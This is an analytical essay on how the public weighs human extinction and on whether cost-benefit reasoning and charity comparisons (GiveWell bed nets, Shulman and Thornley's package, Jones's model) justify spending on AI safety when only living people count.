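Americans asked to rate reasons why extinction would be bad gave the most weight to the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the suffering of the people dying. Participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought both were bad. This comparison doesn't quite separate the loss of the future from the harm to the living, because a painless catastrophe can still kill everyone. But the first two reasons are close to those that Schell and Ord give, and neither depends on how many people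 might live later.

The median American participant put the probability of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. With samples this small, the gap could be due to chance. About three-quarters of participants in each country gave a probability of at least 1%. Coleman and colleagues note that 80 specialists in extinction risk gave a similar median, 6%, in an earlier survey.

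It would be a mistake to conclude that the public has independently reached the experts' view, because lay estimates vary so much with the question:

- In one of Coleman's later studies, which mentioned nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics as examples, the median among people who had received no training was 12%.
- In an older study that they cite, only 3% of participants expected extinction within a hundred years.
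- One-third of Americans believe that the world will end in their lifetime, according to *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, though the end of the world needn't mean extinction to a religious believer.
- In a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. But 57% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, so at least some people must have agreed with both.

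Many people probably have no settled probability until somebody asks for one. So the surveys are better evidence that most people don't consider extinction absurd than that they put its chance at 5%.

### Where extinction stands among other priorities

In Coleman's first study, 92% of participants thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on doing so and should spend 11%. Most (63%) agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general".

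Respondents to that question didn't have to weigh extinction against other priorities. People answered very differently in another study, which asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by importance. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. Its rankings also varied more than those of any other issue, with many people placing it near the top and many near the bottom.

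Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for it to become the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Among the Americans, 71% set a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk, as did 64% of the Chinese participants. Based on these answers, at most 29% of the Americans should have wanted extinction to be the top priority, but 63% had just agreed that it should be.

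The thresholds are high on either measure. A 30% chance of killing 8.2 billion people is about 2.5 billion expected deaths, before counting anyone born later. But the ranking is easier to defend on the present-lives measure than it looks. A 5% chance of extinction this century is 410 million expected deaths. At today's rate of 62 million deaths a year, about 6.2 billion people will die of ordinary causes over the same period. If better healthcare gave one in fifteen of those people as many extra years as a victim of extinction would lose, it could do as much good as removing the entire risk of extinction, which no programme is likely to do.

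That defence fails on the lost-future measure if 10^16 lives are at stake, because even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then be a greater expected loss than all the ordinary deaths of the coming century. So the reasons people give for fearing extinction are largely about the future, but their priorities look more like those of someone who counts mainly the living. People who care about humanity's survival, but only to a limited degree, would answer this way.

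### Two attempts to change priorities

If people decide how much to prioritise extinction by comparing its probability with a threshold, lowering the threshold should make them prioritise it more. Coleman and colleagues tested this with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. The other half answered only the question about the world. The researchers expected the comparison with the city to make people notice how much more was at stake for the world.

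The second experiment, with 568 Americans, tested whether people neglect extinction because they don't know how to reason about unlikely disasters. One group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. In one exercise, a volcano was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people, so preparing for it was worth the cost. Most of the group passed the practice questions, and the researchers told them to use the method in the rest of the survey.

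In both experiments, participants chose between reducing extinction risks and each of five other issues, such as healthcare and education, on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the other issue) to +3 (strongly prefer reducing extinction risks).

| | No city question | City question first | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median threshold for top priority | 20% | 9.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Share whose threshold exceeded their estimate | 75% | 63% | 61% | 77% |
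| Average priority for extinction | +0.54 | +0.64 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The city question halved the threshold but had no clear effect on priorities. Training changed neither the threshold nor priorities, but it lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%. As a result, more people's estimates fell below their thresholds than before, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

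Coleman and colleagues conclude that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, and that people don't seem to derive them from their stated probabilities. Part of the reason may be that hardly anyone has a view on how likely extinction must be to outrank healthcare, so people have to make up a threshold. Someone who has just answered 20% for a city sees that the figure for the whole world should be lower and writes 10%, without caring less about healthcare.

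However, neither experiment rules out that people reason from their beliefs. The city question lowered the threshold to or below the estimate for only about one person in eight. If each of those people had moved a full point towards extinction on the priority scale, the average would have risen by about 0.12. It rose by 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size but is close to the rise expected if people were using their thresholds.

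The training may have taught people to take improbable disasters more seriously while also making them think this disaster was less probable, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Coleman and colleagues mention two other possibilities, that people couldn't transfer the method from volcanoes to extinction, or that they already reasoned roughly this way.

Among people who received neither the city question nor the training, those in the first experiment leaned slightly towards preventing extinction, while those in the second leaned slightly towards the other issues. This gap of 1.2 points is twelve times the effect of the city question. The participants came from the same platform two months apart and rated the same five issues, but the wording and the preceding questions differed. If such details can shift ratings that much, people's priorities may be less fixed than the two failed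 interventions suggest.

### Neglect of the future or a considered judgement

Schubert and his colleagues think that people choose the first step in Parfit's question partly because they focus on the victims and neglect what happens afterwards. The reminder supports this, since it more than doubled the share of people choosing the second step even though it didn't promise a good future. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also more likely to choose the second step, which may mean that careful thought leads people to choose it. But the link was weaker in the United States than in Britain, and people who do well on such tests may differ from others in many ways.

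The reminder wasn't neutral, though. It had "the long-term consequences" in bold type, and people who doubted that survivors could recover were told that recovery was possible. It also pushed answers in only one direction. When an audience member asked Schubert whether he had tried emphasising the suffering instead, he said he hadn't considered it. A reminder of what it would be like for 6.5 billion people to die would be no less relevant, and it might move answers back towards the first step.

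Some people may have considered the future and expected little from it. Schubert said in the talk that participants in a preliminary study expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. He welcomed this because he thought it was easier to change people's minds with facts about progress than with arguments about deep moral convictions. In the published survey, however, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present, or slightly better. Those who expected a better future did consider extinction worse.

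Doubts about recovery matter even more. A committed longtermist who thought the survivors had less than an even chance of rebuilding would also choose the first step, no matter how valuable the future was.

Other answers look more like a rejection of the longtermist's values. Schubert and his colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average response was close to the midpoint, so participants neither clearly accepted nor rejected the third premise of the longtermist argument. Half of the British participants still chose the first step after the reminder, and almost a quarter did so even with a utopia at stake.

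But people can value humanity's future and still choose the first step. With 8.2 billion people alive, the first step kills 4.92 billion more than the second. Someone would therefore choose the first step if they thought losing humanity's future was as bad as four billion deaths, and the second if they thought it was as bad as five billion. The experiment can't distinguish a person who holds the five billion view from Bostrom, for whom the loss is two million times larger. Even the 77% in the utopian version may be far from accepting that a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than a billion lives.

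A further experiment suggests that many people value something other than the number of future lives. In the poster *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between a billion people at a time for 300 years and a million at a time for 300,000 years. The total number of lives was the same and the researchers held happiness constant, yet people preferred the smaller population that lasted longer. A longtermist who counts only lives and happiness should be indifferent. The preference fits Frick's view that humanity is worth sustaining for its own sake, although some people may just have thought that a smaller population would be better for the planet.

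Neglect of the future explains part of the public's answer to Parfit's question, but probably not all of it. Many people give the future more weight once somebody mentions it. The evidence that they would give it overwhelming weight after careful thought is much weaker, because the experiments tested only a short reminder, an imaginary utopia and 15 minutes of arithmetic, and participants did not hear the philosophical arguments on both sides.

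### What is known about AI in particular

Almost all of these participants were volunteers from online survey platforms, so they don't represent their countries. Only 35% of Schubert's main British sample were women. In China, 59 of the 202 people Coleman and colleagues recruited failed an attention check, which left 143. Coleman's findings support Schubert's earlier result that most people think extinction is bad, but the study didn't repeat the comparison between 80% and 100% of people dying. No other independent team seems to have repeated it, and no one appears to have asked people to make that comparison about AI.

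Larger polls ask about extinction from AI. The closest to Coleman's work is *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), which reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Of all respondents, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who thought extinction was likely, nine in ten didn't name AI. Jain thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

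Many of the voters who gave these answers either didn't mean "likely" in the ordinary sense, or thought extinction was far off or impossible to prevent. Indifference to future generations can't explain the answers, since extinction would kill the voters too.

Concern has grown since Coleman and colleagues began their surveys. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports four surveys of about 300 Americans that asked for the three most probable causes of extinction in the next hundred years, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in the latest survey. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI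 ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives (45% and 44%).

None of these polls shows which loss people have in mind. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that an earlier YouGov poll was ambiguous because it asked how concerned people were. One person might answer according to how likely extinction seems, and another according to how terrible it would be. People could also answer "very concerned" whether they fear for their children or for humanity's distant future.

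An AI version of Schubert's experiment could separate concern for progress from concern for humanity itself, but it would have to specify what happens after everyone dies. In the existing experiments, extinction leaves nobody to continue civilisation. If the AIs survived and built a civilisation of their own, as Barnett expects, people who cared about progress might see less difference between 80% and 100% of people dying, while people who cared about humanity itself might see as much difference as before.

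## What governments should pay to protect living citizens

Whenever a rule would save lives at a cost, government agencies have to estimate how much people would give up to be safer. They usually look at what people already pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, or what they accept in exchange for a small increase. Polls that measure only how concerned people are about AI don't provide this information.

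Suppose 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 a year to lower their annual risk of death by one in 10,000. Their total would be $10 million a year, and on average one fewer of them would die each year. The *value of a statistical life* for this group is therefore $10 million. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*, which has almost the same example, stresses that the figure is a price for reducing risk, not for life itself.

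Most of the American evidence comes from wages. Economists compare the pay in riskier and safer jobs, adjust for other differences between them, and treat the remaining difference in pay as the price of the risk. The US Department of Transportation found 15 such studies and rejected six, two of them for implausibly high results (one implied $36 million per life). The other nine averaged $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), last updated in March 2026, puts the figure at $14.2 million for 2025, after adjusting for rising prices and incomes. The department uses the same value for everyone, whatever their age or income.

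### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and ask whether the benefits to the United States alone would justify the cost.

1. The package costs at most $400 billion over ten years and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
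2. A catastrophe would kill at least 5/9 of all people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points. With 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Agencies count later benefits for less. If the government pays the whole cost now and gets the whole benefit in ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces the $1.27 trillion to $646 billion.
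5. Some of the Americans whom the package would protect in 2035 weren't yet born in 2025. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to people who were already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

The last step counts only Americans alive today, and the package's benefits still exceed its cost. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for most of their inputs. With the department's central value for 2021 ($11.8 million), a 3% discount rate and a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate, the benefits to all Americans are about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost. They also leave out people in other countries. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, and fewer than 4% of those are American.

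The 7% rate is the higher of the two that agencies used under guidelines from 2003. The Biden administration replaced those guidelines in 2023, but the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered the budget office to bring them back. The office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

### The $10 billion for AI

Very little of Shulman and Thornley's package concerns AI. Its itemised costs add up to $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. About $300 billion is for biosecurity, including $122 billion for a network that would look for new pathogens in waterways and sewage. Nuclear measures and AI safety would each receive up to $10 billion.

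Ord objected that if the package as a whole is only just worth its cost, some of it probably isn't, and a government should fund only the parts that are. The pandemic measures can be justified separately from the record of past pandemics, though no comparable record exists for AI disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad comes about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of one by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost.

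But the AI part costs so little that a small reduction in risk would justify it. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion breaks even if it saves about 2,800 American lives in expectation, which requires cutting the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. That is about 1/700 of the ten-year risk implied by Ord's estimate for AI. Under the superforecasters' much lower estimate, it is about 5% of the risk, which would be harder to remove, but not absurdly so.

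### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back economic activity in response and lost nearly 4% of GDP. Jones reasons that if AI is at least as dangerous, spending on a similar scale could be worthwhile, though he doesn't claim the Covid response was the right size.

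In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption, *c*, and safety, *x*, during a dangerous period that ends in either extinction or survival. They choose *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*,

where *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consumption now, *δ*(*x*) is the risk of extinction after spending *x*, and *βV* is the discounted value of the life they will have if they survive. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, then satisfies

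*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Jones suggests that effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, is at least 0.01. He assumes a 1% risk and values a life at 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of their income on safety even if they care only about themselves.

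The full model has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with different inputs, all giving future generations no weight. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. If people also care about a future population the size of today's, the best level of spending in the full model rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

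These shares are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. At $10 million per life, lowering someone's risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, four times as much. The model seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If all ten years count as a cost, Jones's main inputs make it best to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and 15.8% of GDP is the right amount if that risk is 10%. The simulations have the same problem.

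The model supports large spending at a 1% risk much less strongly than Jones's conclusion suggests, but it does support such spending for someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years. Jones's simplest calculation supports it even at 1%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or roughly 5% of GDP a year for two decades. That is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and they should pay less to remove only part of it.

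A second economic model has a similar limitation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates what a planner who wants the best for society would give up to make advanced AI safe. Even with the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year. But that payment is for complete safety, which no one can currently buy. The payments also continue forever, so the calculation includes future people as well as those alive now.

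### How much risk the money would remove

Nobody has measured how much any of this spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine an enormous number of worlds that differ only in the ways our evidence leaves open, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every 1,000. They consider this a modest claim. The package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the 1.85% total they assume. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points is a much stronger claim, because the package would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk.

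The guesses about AI differ far more. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of AI catastrophes. Jones's main inputs imply about 0.001%. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package breaks even between the two, at about 0.015% per $1 billion.

Jones's figure is probably too low for the first few billion dollars. In his formula, each dollar does almost as much as the one before until spending reaches a sizeable share of GDP. Shulman and Thornley estimated that less than $100 million a year was being spent on preventing AI catastrophes when they wrote. In a field that small, the best projects are likely to be much better than the average project in a trillion-dollar programme. But some government money might pay for work that AI companies would have done anyway, and it would be hard to tell afterwards whether the spending had prevented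 a disaster.

An agency might refuse to use such guesses. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the lives its rules on fine particles and ozone would save, because it judged its past estimates too uncertain. The agency's head said it would still consider lives saved, ABC News (2026) reported. Researchers know far more about deaths from air pollution than about deaths from AI, so by that standard spending on AI safety has little chance of passing a formal test. But uncertainty doesn't justify assuming that the money would achieve nothing, because a guess can be too low as well as too high.

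### Small risks and the death of everyone

At $7 million each, 330 million Americans are worth about $2.3 quadrillion, which is more than 80 years of the country's GDP and more than they could ever pay to save themselves. The Department of Transportation warns against extrapolating this way. A fixed value per life assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of one in 10,000 would pay $5,000 to avoid a risk of five in 10,000, but payments stop rising in proportion to risk once they take up a large part of a person's income.

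This warning applies less to Shulman and Thornley's estimate than to Jones's figure of $100,000 for a 1% risk. Although the catastrophe is enormous, Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk by only 5.5 in 10,000, spread over a decade. They value that reduction at $3,850 per person before discounting, and the package costs about $1,200. Both amounts are close to the range in which the department considers the method sound.

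Very small risks could create the opposite problem. The American judge Richard Posner, writing about the chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the planet, valued each life at only $50,000 because he conjectured that people demand almost nothing for bearing a minuscule risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that a human life doesn't become less valuable because it is less likely to end, and returns to a standard $5 million. That seems right for a government, which has to add up small risks across millions of people. A one-in-a-million risk of death that each of 330 million people ignores still amounts to about 330 expected deaths.

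Some health economists would use lower values than the Department of Transportation does. They measure benefits in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by their quality. American researchers often cite a limit of $50,000 per QALY for medical treatments. At that price, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $206 billion, so a $400 billion package that achieves only this cut costs more than it is worth. Shulman and Thornley reply that the limit dates from the 1990s and has no principled basis. Updating it for inflation and growth gives over $100,000 per QALY. At $100,000, the same cut is worth about $412 billion.

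The AI part is much less sensitive to these choices. The next table shows how much $10 billion of spending would have to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe to break even. Every row except the second uses a 7% discount rate.

| Assumption | Cut needed, percentage points | Share of Ord's risk for the decade |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life | 0.0015 | 0.15% |
| $14.2 million per life, 3% discount rate | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
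| $7 million, only Americans already alive | 0.0019 | 0.18% |
| $50,000 per QALY | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Britain pays alone, £2 million per life | 0.02 | 2% |
| Posner's $50,000 per life | 0.2 | 20% |

The row for Britain reflects another of Ord's objections. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States and, by his account, values each life at about £2 million, so the full package would fail a cost-benefit test there by a wide margin. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost. Britain could justify the AI part without partners if $10 billion removed 2% of the risk.

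The value of a statistical life may also be too low for this purpose. Regulators in both countries have recommended higher values for deaths from cancer than for deaths from accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered plagues. Estimates based on wages also can't measure what parents would pay to prevent an event that would kill their children too.

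### Why longtermism would ask for too much

The lost-future measure would justify much higher spending, and Shulman and Thornley think this makes it useless as a guide for democratic governments. Suppose a policy would halve everyone's income and lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. It would save about 330 American lives in expectation, worth $2.3 billion at $7 million each, but cost Americans trillions of dollars every year. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, it would also save ten billion of them in expectation, so someone who gave future people full weight should support it.

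Real policies could be nearly as demanding. A government that considered the loss of future generations overwhelmingly bad might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of mildly dangerous fields. It might raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for safety, and regulate new technology so cautiously that people alive today missed out on cures. Voters would soon remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley call its programme democratically unacceptable, meaning no democracy could adopt it and keep it going. They also think imposing it would be wrong.

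They argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis, because the most effective measures pass that test and each further measure achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first probability, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would lower it by only 0.25 more.

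Ord disagreed that longtermism requires governments to spend too much. He argued that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad, including those based on what we owe our ancestors, and that these views justify more spending than cost-benefit analysis does without justifying unlimited sacrifice. Even someone who thinks people matter equally whenever they live can limit what a government may demand of its citizens, just as believing that foreigners matter equally doesn't oblige a country to give away most of its wealth. Ord agreed that halving incomes for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk would be wrong. In *The Precipice*, he proposed raising the world's spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of 1% of its income, and perhaps to 1% in the longer term. That long-term target is about seven times the share of income that Shulman and Thornley's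 package would cost the United States, which is about 0.14% of GDP a year, but it would still be far from ruinous.

He also thought that elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public agrees with them, as some did in ending slavery.

Shulman and Thornley answered that they were criticising only the best-known longtermist argument, which multiplies an enormous number of future lives by a small probability. They accept that other arguments don't justify too much spending, but object that those arguments can't be used to work out how much risk a measure must remove for each billion dollars it costs. This is a fair objection to an appeal to ancestors, which doesn't put a number on how much humanity's survival matters, but it can be met by choosing one. For someone who cares as much about humanity's survival as about everyone now alive, preventing extinction is worth twice as much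 as it would be if only living people counted, so a safety programme needs to lower the risk of extinction by only half as much to be worthwhile. It is harder to decide whose number the government should use.

### What citizens would pay for posterity

Shulman and Thornley would let citizens choose whether to pay more for the sake of future generations. People already pay to protect forests they will never visit, and the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that cost-benefit analysis should include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. Shulman and Thornley call this amount *altruistic willingness to pay*. American agencies have occasionally counted it. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies on average to help those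 who do.

If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects that do little for people now alive, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. That is more than the $1 billion a year the package sets aside for AI. Longtermists could raise the amount by persuading more people, much as environmentalists have done since the 1960s. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not press governments to spend more than the public is willing to pay, partly out of respect for their fellow citizens and partly because people might otherwise fear what longtermists would do with power.

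This proposal keeps future generations in the calculation without letting them dominate it, but the amount people would pay is hard to measure. No job pays less because it helps humanity survive, so researchers can't infer this amount from wages and would have to ask people directly. The Department of Transportation relies on wages partly because the amounts people name in surveys don't reliably rise in proportion to the risk, even for familiar dangers. Someone who offers $5 a year to make extinction less likely might offer the same $5 whether the money removed a tenth of the risk or a millionth.

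## AI safety compared with global health when only living people count

An American agency that values a life at $7 million or more can justify a lot of spending on AI safety. A donor who cares equally about living people everywhere has cheaper ways to help them, because some charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. To compare the options, this donor needs to know what each expected life costs:

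cost per expected life saved = spending ÷ (reduction in risk × people killed)

If malaria nets save a life for $5,000, then $1 billion saves 200,000 people. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 8.2 billion. To save as many people in expectation as the nets, $1 billion of AI safety work must lower the risk of that catastrophe by 200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.0024 percentage points.

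### GiveWell's current figures

The charity evaluator GiveWell publishes the best-known estimates of what it costs to save a life. For grants made from 2022 to 2024, its *Our Top Charities* lists average costs per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their children, and $5,500 for malaria nets.

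In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) estimates that the grant will prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. To prevent as many expected deaths per dollar, $1 billion of AI safety work has to lower the risk of everyone dying by 0.0030 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill five billion people instead of everyone, the required reduction is 0.0049 percentage points, about thirty times the reduction that $1 billion must achieve to pass Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test for Americans.

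GiveWell's estimate is also uncertain. GiveWell rates the grant at 16 times its cost-effectiveness benchmark, with 25th and 75th percentile estimates of 5.4 and 20.8 times. If all of that uncertainty were about the number of deaths prevented, saving a life would cost between about $3,200 and $12,000.

Cash transfers are easier to beat than bed nets. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns in DRC (June 2024)* rated an earlier bed net grant in the same country as about 11 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. For a donor who would otherwise give cash, AI safety needs to do only about a tenth as much good per dollar as nets, which means cutting the risk by roughly 0.0003 percentage points per $1 billion.

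### Counting years instead of lives

Malaria nets mostly save young children, while an AI catastrophe would kill people of every age, so counting years of life instead of lives favours nets. Suppose a child saved from malaria gains 60 years, and the average person alive today has 40 years left, as Bostrom assumes. Nets then cost about $68 per year of life saved.

Other estimates are similar. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses a benchmark of about $100 per life-year for the best global health work. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, gives figures for a broader GiveWell fund in *How the Donor Compass model works*. They add up to about 13,000 life-years per $1 million, or $77 each. The page labels these as lives saved, but that must be an error, since $77 per life would be about one-fiftieth of GiveWell's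 own estimates.

At $68 per year of life saved, $1 billion spent on bed nets buys 14.6 million years of life. Killing everyone alive would destroy 328 billion years of life, so $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of that by 0.0045 percentage points to save as many years in expectation. The next table shows how the required reduction changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Cut in risk that $1 billion must buy, percentage points |
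|---|---|
| Lives, $4,100 each | 0.0030 |
| Years of life | 0.0045 |
| Years of life, catastrophe comes in twenty years | 0.0079 |
| Years of life, AI makes nets 40% less valuable | 0.0027 |
| Years of life, half the children saved aren't born yet | 0.0022 |

People alive today would lose fewer years of life if a catastrophe happened later. If their remaining lifespans range evenly from 0 to 80 years, they would lose an average of 22.5 years in a catastrophe twenty years from now, compared with 40 years in one today.

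The 40% reduction comes from the model that Rethink Priorities (2026) launched in May for donors choosing between causes. The reduction accounts for the possibility that AI will kill the children that nets save, or make nets unnecessary by speeding up medicine. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities said he chose 40% after informally asking several people, without a rigorous model.

The last row applies the present-lives measure literally, counting only people alive today. GiveWell's grant pays for nets from 2027 to 2029, and many of the children who will sleep under them haven't been born yet. The figure of one half for their share is only a guess. Most donors would find it absurd to leave these children out, but a donor who includes them should also include everyone born before an AI catastrophe.

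### Nanda's argument from a 1% risk

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thinks people can agree that this work is important without settling any of the philosophy. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, he argues that effective altruism's main practical conclusions follow if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within your lifetime, or biological threats at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He is sceptical of total utilitarianism and has some sympathy for person-affecting views, but he thinks this has basically no important implications for what he should do.

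A 1% chance of AI killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths. At around 600,000 deaths a year, malaria would take more than a century to kill that many. On these numbers AI is the larger problem, but a donor also needs to know how much each dollar would reduce it. A commenter on Nanda's post objected that a risk can be important without being the best thing to work on, and Nanda called this a fair criticism. He also accepted that someone could agree with his argument and still reasonably put global poverty first.

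The next table gives the cost per expected life saved for different levels of risk and different shares of that risk removed by $1 billion. It assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people.

| Risk of catastrophe | $1 billion removes 1% of it | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,200 | $122,000 | $1.2 million | $12 million |
| 1% | $1,220 | $12,200 | $122,000 | $1.2 million |
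| 10% | $122 | $1,220 | $12,200 | $122,000 |

AI safety costs less per expected life saved than bed nets, at $4,100, in only three of the twelve cases. With a 1% risk, it costs less than nets if $1 billion removes 1% of that risk, but not if it removes 0.1%.

The top left figure uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, which made AI safety thousands of times better than bed nets when measured by lost future value. Under the same assumptions, a donor who counts only living people would pay about three times as much per life saved through AI safety as through nets. The right-hand column uses the share that Jones's main inputs imply, and there nets are much more cost-effective even if the risk is 10%.

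### Rethink Priorities' models

Rethink Priorities has built two models that compare causes directly. The earlier one ran many simulations with inputs drawn from ranges the user chose, mainly to show how those choices affect the uncertainty of the result. A fund uses the 2026 model to guide how it divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The model multiplies each charitable fund's estimated effects by weights for the kind of benefit and how far in the future it comes, then adjusts for the donor's attitude to risk.

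In one of Rethink Priorities' worked examples, an AI safety fund scores about 10^30 and the GiveWell fund about 20,000. These scores don't show which fund is better for living people, because almost all of the AI fund's score comes from effects more than 500 years away, even though the example gives those effects only a tenth of the weight of immediate ones.

Five of the model's fourteen sets of values ignore everything more than a century away. These come closer to the present-lives measure but still count people born in the next hundred years. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities acknowledged that the time weights don't separate person-affecting views very well from doubts about predicting the far future. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model now distinguishes years saved for existing people from years lived by people born later. A donor could give people born later no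 weight, but the answer would still depend on an assumption Rethink Priorities describes as uncertain, which is how much each fund reduces the risk of extinction.

Nick Laing, commenting on the launch, worried that researchers with little background in global health had to make perhaps hundreds of subjective choices. Davis replied that he had helped start a global health charity and that the project's leader had started out as a global health researcher. He also asked critics to name specific choices they thought were wrong, since all of them are public. The estimates of risk reduction would be a good place to start, because donors can't check them against results.

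### Nobody can measure the effect

GiveWell can test whether malaria nets work. For its 2026 grant, it compared nearby Congolese households on opposite sides of provincial borders, where only one side had recently received nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that the nets reduced malaria infections and child deaths. It also estimates from a review of earlier studies that nets lower a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56% for each year of effective protection.

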